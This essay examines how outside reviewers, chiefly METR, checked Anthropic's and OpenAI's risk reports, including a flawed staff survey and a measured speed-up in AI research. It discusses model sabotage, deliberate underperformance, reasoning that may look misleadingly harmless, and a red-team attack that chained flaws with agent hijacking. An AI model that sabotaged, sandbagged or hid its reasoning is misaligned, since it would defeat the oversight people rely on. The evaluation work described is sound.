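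Each sign also has an innocent explanation, which a reader should try to rule out before suspecting a predetermined conclusion. Counting the signs would be a mistake, because there is far more to find in a long report than in a two-page one. A reader learns more if a company is asked about a particular sign and can't or won't answer.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| The main claim is broader or more certain than the argument for it | A summary or diagram shortened the claim, and the people deciding used the full version |
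| Words such as "severe" or "low" have no definition | The company defines them in its framework or another document |
| The report names no result that would have changed the conclusion | The company set a limit beforehand in a separate, dated document |
| The authors admit serious doubts, but the conclusion is as confident as before | They estimated the effect of each doubt and found it too small to matter |
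| Every surprising result gets an explanation that favours release | The authors tested those explanations and would have accepted others |
| The argument works only because it leaves out certain users, tools or kinds of harm | Another current assessment covers them |
| A long list of tests measures much the same thing | The authors treat the tests as one piece of evidence, or varied the difficulty on purpose |
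| The cited evidence does not support the claim next to it | Stronger evidence is confidential, and the company says so and has shown it to an outside reviewer |
| Nobody in the report disagrees | The company asked people who were free to object, and they had no serious objections |

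## Checking how the evidence was produced

Many of these signs have innocent explanations that a reader cannot check. For example, a company that publishes the result of a staff survey rarely publishes the questionnaire, the first answers or the messages its staff exchanged afterwards. METR has seen unpublished material behind three of Anthropic's risk assessments and has published a review of each assessment.

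Its October 2025 review covers a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Its March 2026 review covers a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not automate research.

### Grades, issues and a checklist

METR picks out the main claims in an Anthropic report and gives each one up to three grades. The grade for adequacy of information depends on whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps it could easily have filled. The grade for analytical rigour depends on whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic is appropriately uncertain. The grade for agreement depends on whether there is strong evidence for the claim, including any from outside the report.

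A single overall mark would hide cases where a claim is true but badly argued. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 treated the model's weakness against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) as a sign that it couldn't carry out complicated plans. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objects that this is barely any evidence about how well the model handles complex tasks. It still agrees that the model handled them unreliably, because Anthropic had better evidence for that.

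METR also rates how serious each problem is. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty about a particular claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the main conclusion. A critical issue probably does affect it. METR reported no critical issues in the three reviews.

Some assumptions can't be tested from a model's scores, so METR asked Anthropic to confirm them in writing. The checklist included these:

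- Nobody trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability.
- The model has no unusual tools or abilities that METR doesn't know about.
- METR sees the model's actual reasoning, not a summary, and Anthropic knows of no reason why it would look misleadingly harmless.
- Nobody has seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training, and Anthropic ran monitoring that should have caught this.
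- METR's access is good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic has seen.
- Anthropic is not holding back anything else that a researcher would consider essential.

Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers. It asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which gave them a chance to object if they knew one was wrong. METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately.

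METR had managed only one interview by the time of publication. It revealed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is very little evidence. If one employee in ten knew that an answer was wrong, a single interview would have a 90% chance of missing it, compared with 35% for ten interviews.

METR also looked for internal dissent. It read a draft critique of the report by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to find weaknesses in the company's arguments. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report or on anything the report relied on, such as the Opus 4 system card. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy related to sabotage. This answer is a little narrower than the question, because an employee could think a report was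 wrong without thinking it broke the policy. But the question is easy to ask, and a company that had suppressed an objection would have to lie, avoid answering or disclose it.

### How review changed the reports

The checklist led to at least one important correction. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a worse guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reader could not have found this mistake by studying the first draft, however carefully.

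An earlier version of the October review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared.

Readers can't judge from the numbers alone how much the report improved, because a reviewer may drop an issue after the company fixes the text or after it explains something in private. In the second case, the reviewer has better evidence but the public doesn't. For instance, Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, adjusted for better algorithms. At METR's suggestion, the published report mentions that METR received this estimate. METR agreed with keeping the figure itself secret, and added that it couldn't directly verify the figure.

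For one of the nine remaining minor issues, METR wanted Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would have changed the conclusion. This issue matters more than its grade suggests, because readers need that information to judge whether the conclusion was predetermined. Overall, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low.

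METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar verdict on Opus 4.6, agreeing that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's revisions removed two significant and six minor issues. METR published reviews of both the report Anthropic originally submitted and the revised version, and recommends the review of the original.

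The March review also marks which issues METR dropped or downgraded because of private correspondence. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and that staff had done a basic check that these looked no worse than the rest. This account of the failure and Anthropic's response to it, along with other details of the scan, made METR confident enough to downgrade a significant issue to a minor one.

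### The survey of sixteen staff

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic could easily rule this out if a model scored below set limits on automated tests. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those limits, scoring 0.613 on one set of research tasks where the limit was 0.6. According to the model's system card, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on impressions of the model's work and on a survey of 16 technical staff.

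The survey's key question was whether the model, with better tools and software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people chose the lowest answer, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the last five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic then wrote that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined", and rated the risk from automated research as very low.

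Outsiders could see part of the problem at once. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not expect the model to be dangerous but noted that only 11 of 16 respondents had given a strong signal at first, and saw a clear potential for groupthink and social pressure. METR could investigate further because Anthropic gave it the questionnaire and some details of the follow-up.

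| Flaw | METR's grade | Remedy METR recommended |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer was "<50%" | Significant | Add an answer such as "<1%", or let people give any percentage |
| Staff may misjudge what AI can do for their work | Significant | Describe what access they had and for how long, and collect other evidence |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant, until Anthropic agreed to correct it | Report fifteen answers and one non-answer |
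| The title and wording pointed towards ruling the threshold out | Minor | Use neutral wording |
| Anthropic followed up only with the five who gave higher answers | Minor | None specific |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor | Survey more people |
| The risk report left out the word "modest" | Minor, until Anthropic agreed to correct it | Put the word back |

The lowest answer option, "<50%", was the biggest problem. Somebody who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a researcher had to tick the same box as somebody who thought the chance was one in a thousand. Suppose that, after the follow-up, eleven people put the chance at 5% and five put it at 40%. The average would be about 16%, which nobody would call very low, but all sixteen would have ticked "<50%" and Anthropic could have written the same sentence.

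The survey's title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its opening line described it as one of the main inputs on ruling ASL-4, a higher level of protection, "out or in". Every participant therefore knew that a high answer might create obligations for their employer. METR did not think it inappropriate to mention the purpose. It was more concerned about the combination of the stated purpose and the heading above the key question, which asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". People tend to stay close to an expectation they have just heard, particularly one from their employer.

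The follow-up could only reduce the number of worrying answers. Tarn's graders made the same mistake when they rechecked only the protocols they had judged workable. Anthropic's explanation for the five answers also raises doubts about the other eleven. If nearly a third of the respondents had misread the question or changed their minds when asked about it, some of the others might have done so too. If each of the eleven independently had a 10% chance of having wrongly given a low answer, the chance that at least one had done so would be 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%.

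One of the five never said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. The missing answer matters because this person's first answer had been worrying, and because "none of the participants" is a much stronger claim than "none of those who answered". Having fifteen answers instead of sixteen hardly weakens the sample in itself.

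The questionnaire asked staff what the model could do with "modest" improvements to the software around it, but Anthropic's summary in the risk report left out the word "modest". According to Anthropic's own system card, some respondents thought that Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with powerful enough software. In one test, an experimental setup had more than doubled the model's performance. A reader of the risk report could easily have concluded that staff had ruled out much more than they had.

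METR's remaining doubt, that staff may misjudge how much AI helps them, would apply to a better survey too. In its earlier trial, experienced developers believed that AI was speeding up their work when it was slowing them down. Staff may be even worse at guessing what a new model could do with tools that nobody has built yet, and some of the use they were judging was of unfinished versions of Opus 4.6. Adding a "<1%" option would let them express more confidence without making their estimates more accurate. METR therefore also recommended tracking measures such as how quickly algorithms become more efficient and how much a company spends on different parts of AI research.

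Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument, both of which METR graded as significant. First, Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that models would automate it first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. Second, Anthropic considered only full automation, but progress could also become dangerously fast if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people just chose the direction. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, probably mostly because of AI, which makes the second gap look more important than it did in May.

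### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. But METR judged that "the evidence presented in the report is inadequate to establish this". If it had relied on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

METR based its agreement on two other sources. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic's private correspondence, which included examples of the model's mistakes, also helped, but METR didn't think it was enough without the outside evidence.

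METR found no critical issues partly because it already had good reasons of its own to accept Anthropic's conclusion. A critical issue is one that makes METR doubt the conclusion. Without those reasons, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have graded some of the same issues as critical if the reply had been unconvincing. The absence of critical issues therefore does not by itself show that Anthropic's argument was basically sound.

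METR's verdict in May is good evidence that Opus 4.6 was not dangerous in this way. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic had adequate grounds for saying so when it released the model in February, because nobody then had months of public use to look back on. The next model will also come out before the public has used it. The review did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable.

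### Whether the flaws show intent

Four of the flaws made the model look less capable than the raw answers did: the wording, the one-sided follow-up, the missing answer and the missing word. If careless mistakes were independent and equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of all four going this way would be 1 in 16. It is therefore reasonable to suspect a common cause.

But the cause may simply be that the people who wrote the survey expected the model to fall short. Someone with that expectation would write "we don't expect to see" without being told to, and would be surprised by the five high answers but not by the eleven low ones. Reviewers checking whether a company has understated a risk are also more likely to notice mistakes that understate it. Anthropic made at least one mistake that overstated the risk. It told METR privately that one of its sabotage experiments had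 methodological problems, and that the model had probably performed worse than Anthropic had reported.

The follow-ups raise an obvious concern about whether Anthropic pressured the five employees. In March, METR was very uncertain how much pressure had been involved. By May it had learned more and had no reason to think that the follow-ups put strong pressure on staff to imply a lower risk, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR's finding deserves considerable weight, but summaries from the company would be unlikely to reveal mild pressure. An employee who gets a direct message asking whether they really meant their answer may feel some pressure even if the sender intends none.

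Anthropic also had less reason to rig this survey than it might seem. According to Anthropic, a model that crossed the threshold would have needed ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals. Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage report to that standard anyway, so that it wouldn't have to depend on a subjective judgement about the threshold, and it published the report shortly after the launch. A different survey result might have been embarrassing or delayed the release a little, but it would not obviously have prevented the release.

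Anthropic also acted openly. It published the original split of answers in the system card, gave METR the questionnaire, and told METR about the person who never answered. It could have vetoed METR's review but didn't.

The evidence therefore fits confirmation bias better than a deliberate plan, but it doesn't show whether any realistic survey result would have changed the verdict. The most worrying detail is that the published count was zero even though one high answer was never withdrawn. An auditor could ask to see the follow-up messages and speak to the five people in private. The auditor could also ask how many yes answers Anthropic would have needed to declare the threshold reached, and whether anyone had written that number down before the survey went out.

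### What OpenAI did with METR's advice

At OpenAI, METR has mostly tested models itself and used unpublished information to check that its results weren't misleading. It did this for GPT-5 in 2025, when OpenAI became the first company to answer the checklist. METR says in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident in its measurements. It concluded, and later restated, that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research, or through models copying themselves and operating beyond anyone's control.

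The public can check little of this. Lucas Sato of METR said the published GPT-5 report left out details and exact wording from the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of these cuts affected the conclusions or the tone.

The GPT-5 work encouraged METR to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of single models, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot of this approach. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the pilot, which covered the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI updated its answers to the key claims in the pilot's questionnaire.

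METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss-120b before the model's release, whereas Anthropic's models were already in use when METR reviewed the reports on them. OpenAI planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which would let anyone retrain it for harmful purposes. Before doing so, OpenAI itself wanted to retrain the model for biology and hacking, to find out whether an attacker could push it to the High threshold. It first tried its method on an older model, o4-mini, and asked METR and other outside experts to criticise it. It then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of their advice, so the reviewers could affect the tests on which OpenAI would base its decision.

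OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations that concerned better elicitation or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days (METR, 2025). It did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. METR read an early draft of OpenAI's paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of the tests on o4-mini, and then made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

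One of the four biology tests, ProtocolQA, measures how well a model finds errors in published laboratory protocols. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the experts on the other three, so a High rating seemed to depend heavily on this one. METR asked for more checks on it, and OpenAI fixed problems in an earlier version that had made models look better than they were. This correction looks less suspicious than most that lower a dangerous-capability score just before a release, because the request for checks came from outside OpenAI, and OpenAI reran all the models and added a new test built from unpublished protocols.

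OpenAI also acted on METR's other urgent requests about elicitation. It trained the model on protocols with deliberate errors, so that the retrained version had practised something close to the test. For one test, it showed how performance changed with more attempts. It also described the attacker it had in mind and reported how often refusals had affected the scores.

According to METR, OpenAI reported that it had adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to 8, possibly because METR considered one urgent request only partly addressed. Across all the outside reviewers, OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones, and it gave reasons for rejecting the other three urgent ones. One of these recommendations was to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test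 because it gave a safety signal that no other test did. But keeping it may also have made a High rating harder to reach, since it was the only one of the four tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

OpenAI only partly met one of METR's requests, which was for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI first answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that includes test results, threats and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure for registering them. METR also removed a passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft on this point, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential.

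If OpenAI fixed its thresholds before it saw the scores, that would be strong evidence that the scores could have changed the rating, but outsiders can't give that claim much weight without seeing a dated copy of the thresholds. METR would like companies to publish thresholds and keep them the same between releases. New tests make that difficult, so as a compromise it suggests that companies update the thresholds regularly but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra gives a threshold for each of the main biology tests, but it was published with the scores in the same document.

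## When an outside measurement disagrees with the report

METR's review in May 2026 showed that Anthropic had argued poorly for its claim about automated research, but did not show how fast that research was going. In the autumn, METR measured the speed and found more acceleration than Anthropic had described in its August Risk Report. Five days after METR published the figure, Anthropic announced that it had reached a threshold that it said in August it had not reached.

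### What Anthropic said in August

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met when AI doing AI research doubles the pace of AI progress, compared with the rate before AI began to speed it up. The company treats the threshold as an early warning. Its greatest fear, according to the August report quoted by thezvi, is AI that keeps improving AI until one year brings the equivalent of a thousand- to ten-billion-fold scale-up.

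In February the policy had described the threshold as making two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the growth of AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. The difference is large, since a team that spends half its time waiting for experiments and doubles the speed of everything else finishes its projects only 1.33 times as fast.

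Anthropic had promised several measures by the time its models reached the threshold, including ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers, central logs of all critical AI development, and internal attacks on its safeguards that beat its bug bounty participants combined. In August thezvi judged that the company was not close to completing them all. Declaring the threshold met would therefore have been awkward, although it would not have automatically stopped a release.

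In the August report, Anthropic concluded that models could not replace all of its research scientists and engineers, and that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. Its evidence on replacement included CoBench, a test in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had once solved. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview already solved reliably, and took 85% as the score of a model that could fully replace its research staff. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and the unreleased Model 2 62.8%.

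These scores are good evidence against full replacement if 85% is the right threshold, but they provide little evidence about speed. A model that can diagnose more than half of such problems could greatly speed up the people working with it. METR (2026) had pointed out this gap in May.

Anthropic measured the pace of progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Its Opus models were on the old trend line, and its Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic believed AI had not caused the jump to Mythos. According to Benzinga, Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast the work would go without AI.

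Anthropic rated the risk as low, but with less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company acknowledged that it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A careful reader in August could already see that the "no" was tentative, but could not tell whether the true figure was 1.2 or 1.9.

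### What METR measured

Anthropic invited METR, which began work there on 12 August, two days before the company published its report, and finished on 29 October. Co-founder Sam McCandlish, who leads much of the company's safety work, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the process started earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating.

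METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes much of it (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors). METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration collected data and did some of the analysis.

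METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause of the speedup.

| Figure | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 62.8% on CoBench, against a mark of 85% | Model 2 with a model that could replace the research staff | It doesn't measure speed |
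| 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Growth on the index since October 2025 with growth before | It includes causes other than AI |
| About 2 times (roughly 1.3 to 3) | METR's judgement of the pace in October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025 | Much of the evidence is secret |
| About 12 times | Staff members' output with AI and without it | The answers came from informal polls |

Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported the last figure. It was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered it very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company. But the figure doesn't contradict the other estimates. Suppose AI makes half of a 12-month project twelve times as fast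 and leaves the other half, mostly waiting for experiments, unchanged. The project now takes 6.5 months, so the team is only 1.85 times as fast.

METR had doubts about its own estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR used, its estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 (1.9/1.2). METR added that its figure could turn out too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

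In a separate review of the August report, METR compared the public version with a private one and with other unpublished data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR was criticizing what Anthropic told the public in August, not just finding that the report had since become outdated. However, this conclusion does not establish that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

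### Whether the facts changed after August

Anthropic's defenders could point out that the August report covered events only up to 15 July. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie* says that in September Anthropic reported Claude leading 26% of certain research tasks for future models, up from less than 1% a few months earlier. METR also thought that AI's contribution had grown.

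The published estimates rose too. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, from 22 September, put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and its card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's figure was higher, at 1.9, because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is therefore at least partly due to a change in the data and can't be read as progress between two dates.

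The timing can't explain the whole disagreement. The year from October 2025, at 1.9 times the old rate, brought as much progress as 22.8 months at the old rate. About nine of the twelve months came before the July cut-off. If Anthropic had still been progressing at the old rate in those nine months, it would have had to fit the other 13.8 months of progress into the last three, at 4.6 times the old rate, well above the top of METR's range (3 times). If the rate after July was at most 3 times the old one, the average before July was at least 1.5 times.

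This estimate is rough, because scores jump whenever a model is finished and the 1.9 is uncertain. It still suggests that Anthropic's progress had sped up a good deal by mid-July, though the pace may not have doubled. Anthropic could have been right that it was below the threshold and still have led readers to underestimate the speed.

In a securities filing of 2 November, translated in IT之家's *Anthropic 警示：AI 递归自我改进（RSI）近在眼前*, Anthropic warned investors that it had been slow to notice large increases in its research speed, and might be again. Companies about to sell shares have legal reasons to list every possible failing, but this one is unusually specific, so it makes an honest mistake in August more plausible.

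### Whether Anthropic chose a favourable measure

An assessment could also have come out low because of which models Anthropic counted. As thezvi notes, someone looking only at public models can argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument no longer works when the newer internal models are included. Only Anthropic had those models' scores as each one was finished.

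The index may also have been a poor measure of Model 2. That model was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress, but it beat Mythos 5 by 12.5 percentage points on CoBench. thezvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it many general skills. If so, the index would understate progress in the kind of model that speeds up research.

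Anthropic's choice to set aside the Mythos jump deserves the most suspicion, because a company that finds a special cause for every jump will never detect an acceleration. But METR's findings give Anthropic some support. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and work on Mythos Preview, which contractors were using by April, may well have begun around then.

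METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration AI caused also favours Anthropic. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. For AI alone to double the pace, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast. That figure is well within METR's range, so we can't tell from the data whether Anthropic was over the threshold even in October.

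There is little evidence that Anthropic deliberately chose favourable measures. It disclosed in August that its confidence had fallen, and it had already arranged for outsiders to examine its data. A company trying to hide an acceleration would be unlikely to do that unless it expected to be able to redact the results. It seems more likely that Anthropic relied on measures that were easy to produce but poor at detecting the change it was looking for.

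### Whether the threshold allowed either answer

In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic said that it might soon meet the threshold, based on internal estimates and expectations for its next models. It had not found that any current model crossed the threshold, and was still assessing the data. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and explicitly not on its observations of current ones.

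The facts had very little time to change in the eight days between 2 and 10 November. Anthropic could have finished its assessment in that time, or METR's report could have persuaded it. But on 10 November it gave much the same basis for its conclusion as it had given on 2 November for saying only that it might reach that point soon. The clearest difference is that it now treated expected acceleration as enough.

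If expected acceleration was enough in November, it should have been enough in August too. By 15 July Anthropic had trained or nearly trained Model 2 and was presumably planning the next two models. If the company's forecasts already pointed to a doubling, the August report could have been right about observed progress but wrong about the threshold.

Under this wording, Anthropic also has to decide which years count as the period before AI sped things up, how to separate AI's contribution from everything else, and whether faster progress on checkable tasks counts as faster progress overall. Ajeya Cotra of METR read METR's report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Someone using the 80% figure and a strict reading of "attributable" could reasonably have disagreed.

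Progress did speed up, and Anthropic's measures were slow to detect it, but what the company counted explains more of the disagreement. Even with much better data, it moved from "not yet" to "yes" by changing what it counted.

It moved in the cautious direction, to its credit. In August thezvi predicted that AI companies would find a way around a threshold they had crossed harmlessly, and would act as if they had crossed one when a model was obviously risky. The November announcement fits the second half of that prediction. A less flattering reading is that a company preparing to sell shares may be happy to tell investors its technology is advancing very fast. IT之家 mentions this suspicion but thinks readers should take the warning seriously anyway.

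### What would separate the explanations

Anthropic could answer most of these questions with documents it already has. If someone repeated METR's calculation using only the scores available on 15 July, the result would show how much the facts changed afterwards. An estimate close to 1.2 would largely justify the August report, while one close to 1.9 would mean the company had missed or played down what its own data showed. Earlier drafts would show whether staff had tried other baselines and dropped those that gave higher figures.

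The most useful evidence on the threshold would be Anthropic's forecasts for Models 3 and 4 from before 15 July, and any note from that time on how it understood "expected". The private version of the August report would also help. If it gave a higher estimate than the public version, the problem was what Anthropic told the public, and better measurement would not have fixed it.

METR has read the private version and saw forecasts for a future model, so it may know some of the answers, but the public can't check them. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In a few cases, Anthropic had never given METR the information. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say which depended on redacted material, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely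 on its judgement more than is ideal.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The risk of helping other developers is a serious reason to withhold the methods. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a single number, such as what the index implied on 15 July, because a rival would learn very little from it about how to train a model. McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and he promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

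### Measuring the quantity instead of judging the text

Within days of the August report's publication, thezvi found a weak point in it. He had trouble reconciling a graph that showed little acceleration from AI with Anthropic's belief that there was a lot. But even a very good reader could conclude from the report only that the claim lacked support. The true speed could have been anything from barely faster to more than double. METR's measurement narrowed that range to between 1.5 and 2.8 on the index.

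A measurement also depends less on anyone's motives. METR takes donations but no payment from the companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. According to thezvi, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias a less likely explanation of the result. But the measurement was only partly independent, because METR used Anthropic's index and scores and had help from Anthropic's staff. An error in the index would have carried over into METR's estimate.

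METR's measurement was also slow. It came out twelve weeks after the August report, and Anthropic finished training at least one more model in the meantime. At twice the old pace, twelve weeks bring as much progress as twenty-four used to. METR should be able to avoid most of the delay next time, because it now has a method it could rerun whenever Anthropic finishes a model.

The measurement would be much more useful if Anthropic and METR agreed beforehand on the baseline years, the models to include, how to divide the credit between AI and other causes, and whether a forecast counts. They would also need a rule for an interval that includes 2, as METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 does. Anthropic's older policy required it to show that a model was below a threshold, which it could not have done with that interval. In August it reported what it believed, and a company can believe it is below the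 threshold as long as the interval includes the threshold.

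## Who reviews, with what expertise, access and independence

METR could check the pace of Anthropic's research because it knew how to measure it and Anthropic gave it the data. But in its review of the February report, METR said it lacked the expertise to look deeply into cybersecurity or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it did not review the parts on chemical and biological weapons. The value of an outside review therefore depends on which parts the reviewers could judge, what the company let them see, and whether the company could have stopped them from publishing.

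### What a reviewer has to know

Reviewing a risk assessment takes a team, because hardly anyone has all the skills required. The team needs someone who knows the threat, such as how people grow and spread pathogens, and someone who knows how tests of AI models go wrong. It also needs a safety engineer to look for dangers the report leaves out, and a statistician to judge how much weight to give the answers of sixteen employees.

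OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example of why a mix of expertise matters. In July 2025, a team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. The team found two security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the whole attack worked about half the time. The team had experts in both cybersecurity and AI agents, and security testers without expertise in AI agents might have stopped at the first conclusion.

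Experts on weapons are especially scarce. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, examines Anthropic's claim that this model can't replace the specialists needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic relied mostly on expert judgement, possibly from fewer than ten people, and only three of them assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. If a third of all qualified chemists thought the model reached the threshold, there would still be about a 30% chance, or (2/3)³, that three chosen at random would all say it didn't. With ten chemists, the chance would fall below 2%.

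The reviewers also questioned one of the automated tests, in which people had two to three hours to design RNA sequences and the model could use a million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes), worth about $50. They estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model may be better at the task than its score suggests. They still agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold. They were most worried that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outsiders a nearly final version to examine for other dangers.

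Anthropic's criteria for reviewers do not solve this problem. In its policy, the company asks for significant experience with tests of dangerous abilities and stresses knowledge of how such tests can mislead, but a reviewer could have both without knowing any biology. Anthropic can divide a report among reviewers by subject, and something like this happened with the August report. METR reviewed the chapters on misalignment and automated research, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

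Dividing the review among specialists is sensible, but they can miss dangers that don't belong to any one speciality. For example, a software flag stopped Anthropic's biology filters from running on contractors' conversations, and a biologist would have had little reason to look for such a flag.

### What government institutes can add

Government institutes have some of the missing expertise, including in national security. The UK's AI Security Institute has been better than Anthropic's other sources at finding ways past the company's filters.

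OpenAI works with both the British and the American institute under voluntary agreements. A company can decline such an agreement or let it lapse, and what an institute may publish about an unreleased model presumably depends on the terms. The public often learns of an institute's results from the company's documents. OpenAI's system card for Astra, for instance, includes unflattering results from the British institute. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but readers can't tell what else the institute found.

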